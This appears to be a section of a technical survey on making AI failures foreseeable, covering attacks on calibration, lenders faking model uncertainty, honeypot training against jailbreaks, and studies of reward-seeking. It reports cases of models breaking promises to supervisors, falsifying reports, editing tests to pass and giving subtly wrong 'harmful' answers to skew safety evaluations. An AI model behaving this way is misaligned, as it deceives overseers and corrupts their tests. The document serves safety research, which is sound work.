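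One defence is to calculate how much an attack could degrade the warning signal. Emde and colleagues start with a classifier that has a guarantee for each input that no change below a certain size can alter its answer or move its confidence outside a known range. The Brier score is worst when every right answer has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong answer has the highest. In the earlier example of ten answers with graded confidences, the Brier score was 0.20. If an attacker could shift each confidence by up to 0.1, the worst score would be 0.29, which is worse than the 0.24 for stating 60% every time. A developer who knew this would not rely on those confidences where attacks are likely.

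Calibration error is harder to bound because a small shift in confidence can move an answer into another bin, so Emde and colleagues approximate the worst case. They also train classifiers on inputs designed to spoil calibration, which can improve the bounds. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses altered inputs to protect a classifier's accuracy, is an unreliable substitute. On ImageNet photographs, it reduced the calibration error under the strongest attack tested from 47% to 14%, but raised the error without an attack from 3.7% to 9.0%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it made calibration worse both with and without an attack.

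*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on the calibration error of a finished classifier, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. The limit for each confidence bin is the sum of the measured calibration error, an allowance for the small number of examples, and the most that confidence could shift under a small change to the input. On medical images similar to those used to set the limits, the actual error stayed within them in 90% to 99% of bins. On images that differed, it did so in only 23% to 57% of bins for one network. The limits were also loose for two networks, differing from the actual error by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, so a bin with an error of 0.05 might have a limit of 0.4. The calculation also approximates how far confidence can shift, so it doesn't give a strict guarantee.

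Systems that hand cases to experts have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that altered inputs can change who receives a case, so an expert who charges per case might profit from altering them. The paper's defence, SARD, adds a penalty to the deferral loss for the largest change a small alteration could cause in the system's preferences between experts. This penalty resembles those used in consistency training, but applies to the choice of expert. The classifier and experts stay fixed. The table compares SARD with ordinary deferral training under a general attack on the allocation of cases.

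| Task and measure | Ordinary, no attack | SARD, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | SARD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, accuracy | 72.8% | 67.0% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Object detection, average precision (higher is better) | 44.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The defence lowered accuracy by almost nothing on two tasks but by 5.8 points on photographs. On photographs, it raises average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 15% of cases. A developer might still use it if attacks are rarer, since attackers can choose the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

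### Operators who fake uncertainty

An operator may benefit from making its model's warnings false. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would risk a discrimination case if it refused them openly. The lender trains its model to report low confidence on those applicants, then sends them to a burdensome review that many will abandon. The model still predicts correctly whether they would repay, so an audit of its accuracy does not reveal the false warnings.

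The researchers trained such models on several data sets. The table shows that accuracy changed little but calibration worsened. The last column gives the gap between accuracy and average confidence in the bin where the faked confidences fell.

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy | Overall calibration error | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |
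| Faces | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |

On the loan data, an overall calibration error of 0.029 would look respectable, so an auditor has to examine each bin. Even the gap of 0.11 in the affected bin understates the miscalibration. The training pushed the model's confidence on the targeted group towards 60%, but the model classified 94% of that group correctly. The gap was probably smaller because the same bin also held other applicants about whom the model was truly unsure. An auditor who suspects that a particular group was targeted could expose the problem more clearly by measuring calibration within that group, as multicalibration requires.

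A lender may refuse to hand over its model, and an auditor can't trust the confidences the lender reports without checking them. The proposed check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the auditor learns only whether the model passed. The lender first commits to a model and can't swap it for another later. The auditor then supplies cases with known outcomes. The lender proves that the confidence for each case came from the committed model, and that accuracy and average confidence differ by less than a public threshold in every bin.

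The proof takes under a second per case for the small models used on loans and incomes, so a thousand cases would take 7 to 12 minutes. For the face model, each case takes 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication, so a thousand would take nearly four days. The auditor's cases must also include enough people from the targeted group. Detection became steadily less reliable as the researchers removed such people from the test data. A failed check is only a reason to investigate, because models can be miscalibrated by accident.

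### Failures that yield little to an attacker

Developers can also try to make successful attacks less useful. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, generated responses that address a harmful request and sound dangerous but give no usable help. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that draws attackers away from real targets. The training penalises both honeypots and truly harmful responses, but ranks honeypots as the lesser failure with the loss

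L = −log σ(β(s_h − s_d − m)).

Here s_h and s_d are the average log-probabilities per token of a honeypot response and a dangerous response to the same request, m is a margin, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the honeypot becomes more likely relative to the dangerous response. The model should still refuse, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the attacker should receive a useless response.

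Simko and colleagues added this training to two existing defences. One pushes the probability of harmful text below a limit, and the other, called circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activations associated with it. They tested the models with a program that learned from its earlier attacks. For the results in the table, a standard judge from HarmBench classified responses as harmful or not, and a stronger judge checked for concrete, usable guidance. Each entry gives the result without honeypots first, then the result with them.

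| Model and defence | Harmful, standard judge | Usable, stronger judge | Usable divided by harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, probability limit | 75% → 55% | 58% → 32% | 77% → 59% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breaking | 38% → 47% | 13% → 20% | 33% → 43% |
| Qwen-3 8B, probability limit | 71% → 41% | 60% → 39% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breaking | 65% → 53% | 44% → 8% | 68% → 16% |

Usable responses became rarer in three of the four cases. The last column roughly indicates whether the remaining failures also became less useful, and it improved in only two cases. For Qwen with the probability limit, most of the benefit seems to have come from fewer failures, although human raters also scored its responses as less usable (1.71 out of 4, down from 2.43). With circuit breaking, their usability rating for Qwen fell from 1.95 to 0.84.

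Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points, a small loss in capability. But honeypots did not consistently help in a harder test where the attacker could optimise directly for usable content.

Honeypots also make it harder for an attacker to tell which attempts succeeded, and repeated attempts achieve little without that knowledge. An attacker who relies on a cheap automatic judge will collect many useless responses, and will have to either pay for a better judge or read the responses. The stronger judge in this study is openly available, so honeypots make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

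### Failures that look worse than they are

Honeypots can also mislead developers, who use the same automatic judges. Four common judges marked 84% to 95% of the honeypots as harmful, compared with 92% to 96% of the truly harmful responses. The stronger judge, which was instructed to look for honeypots, still rated 36% of them as usable, compared with 78% of the harmful responses.

An experiment that varied the strength of the preference for honeypots shows how this could lead to a wrong decision. The standard judge marked 58% of attacks as successful without the preference and 66% with a strong preference, so a developer who chose a defence by that judge alone would have ranked the strong preference below no preference. But the share of successes that gave usable help fell from 58% to 43%, so usable responses fell from about 34 to 29 per hundred attacks. A weak preference reduced them further,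 to about 25 per hundred.

Some models behave like this without honeypot training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong. The tendency varies unpredictably within a family of models, and more capable models do it more convincingly. A safety test could then overstate how much harm a model does in practice. It could also understate what the model can do, if testers try the instructions, find that they fail and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The paper also reports that probes of internal activations can detect the behaviour, which gives developers a check that doesn't depend on how the text sounds.

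### When the model learns about the observer

A model can satisfy several training objectives meant to make its failures foreseeable without serving their purpose. For example, if training rewards only calibration, the model can give up on a task and correctly predict that it will fail. It can also describe itself vaguely or become predictably worse. None of these shortcuts requires the model to know that an observer exists. A model that did know could behave as forecast only when it expected the forecast to affect its reward.

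In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a related tendency. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores it, will reward. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. This conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that everyone else wants it too.

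In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, and a test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. Across 14 programming evaluations, the models' stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks, also moved towards the grader's preference during training. When the documents set other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other, the results changed much less.

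If each belief is equally common, these figures mean that a forecaster who knows which belief the late version holds can correctly predict 89% of the time whether it will keep its promise, while one who doesn't know can be right only 52% of the time. For the early version, both would be right 68% of the time. Reward-seeking can therefore make a model more predictable to its developers and less predictable to everyone else.

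A foreseeability reward could go wrong in this way if a model treats the grader's wishes as separate from the developer's, and the study shows that a model can come to do so. The study does not show that training for foreseeable failure causes reward-seeking, because the o3 run did not reward forecasts, calibration or accurate self-description. The evidence of growth also comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

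The risk probably depends on who or what gives the reward. When an answer key is used to check whether a model's stated confidence was accurate, knowledge about the observer helps the model only where the key is wrong. When another model judges a self-description or a proof, the model being trained can exploit any systematic mistake the judge makes. Learning to exploit such mistakes may also make a model more responsive to graders' preferences elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of programming style, it swung 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the swing only from 2 to 15 points.

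Rewarding a model can also encourage unintended habits. In a simulation described in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that had no effect on reward became more common during training when it tended to occur alongside actions that affected reward.

### Held-out observers and fresh tasks

As one safeguard, the developer can base the reward on one set of observers, then test whether others, of different kinds and strengths, also get better at foreseeing the model's failures. If only the training observers improve, the model has probably adapted to them. The Self-CTRL experiments did part of this by using Llama judges for the reward and Gemini for the test, and the forecastability experiments included forecasting methods that were not used in training. An observer stays held out only if the developer doesn't use its results to choose between training runs, because repeated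 selection would also fit the model to that observer.

Testing on fresh tasks guards against a similar mistake. Simko and colleagues chose their honeypot settings using one type of attack and tested them on another. For Llama with circuit breaking, the chosen setting reduced the average attack success rate from 52% to 47% for the first type but raised it from 47% to 55% for the second. Results from the first type alone would have made the setting look like an improvement.

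A foresight test that uses fresh tasks should also keep answer keys, scoring programs and the observer's forecasts out of the model's reach, because the model may exploit them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current models often take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

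Neither safeguard would expose a model that tries to satisfy any observer it notices. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that shares its developer's aims, so a wider range of training tasks may not remove the tendency and could even strengthen it. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If that holds for real models, adding more observers to the reward could teach a model to please observers in general, which is another reason to keep some observers out of the reward.

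Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it, and should use game theory to examine what a test result would prove about such systems. A developer could put this into practice with the method of contrasting beliefs, training copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the observer rewards, then checking whether the copies still fail where forecast. If they fail elsewhere, the forecasts depended on the model's beliefs about being scored. If they still fail where forecast, the result is harder to interpret, because the copies may not have absorbed the new beliefs, and a more capable model might recognise that someone had planted them.
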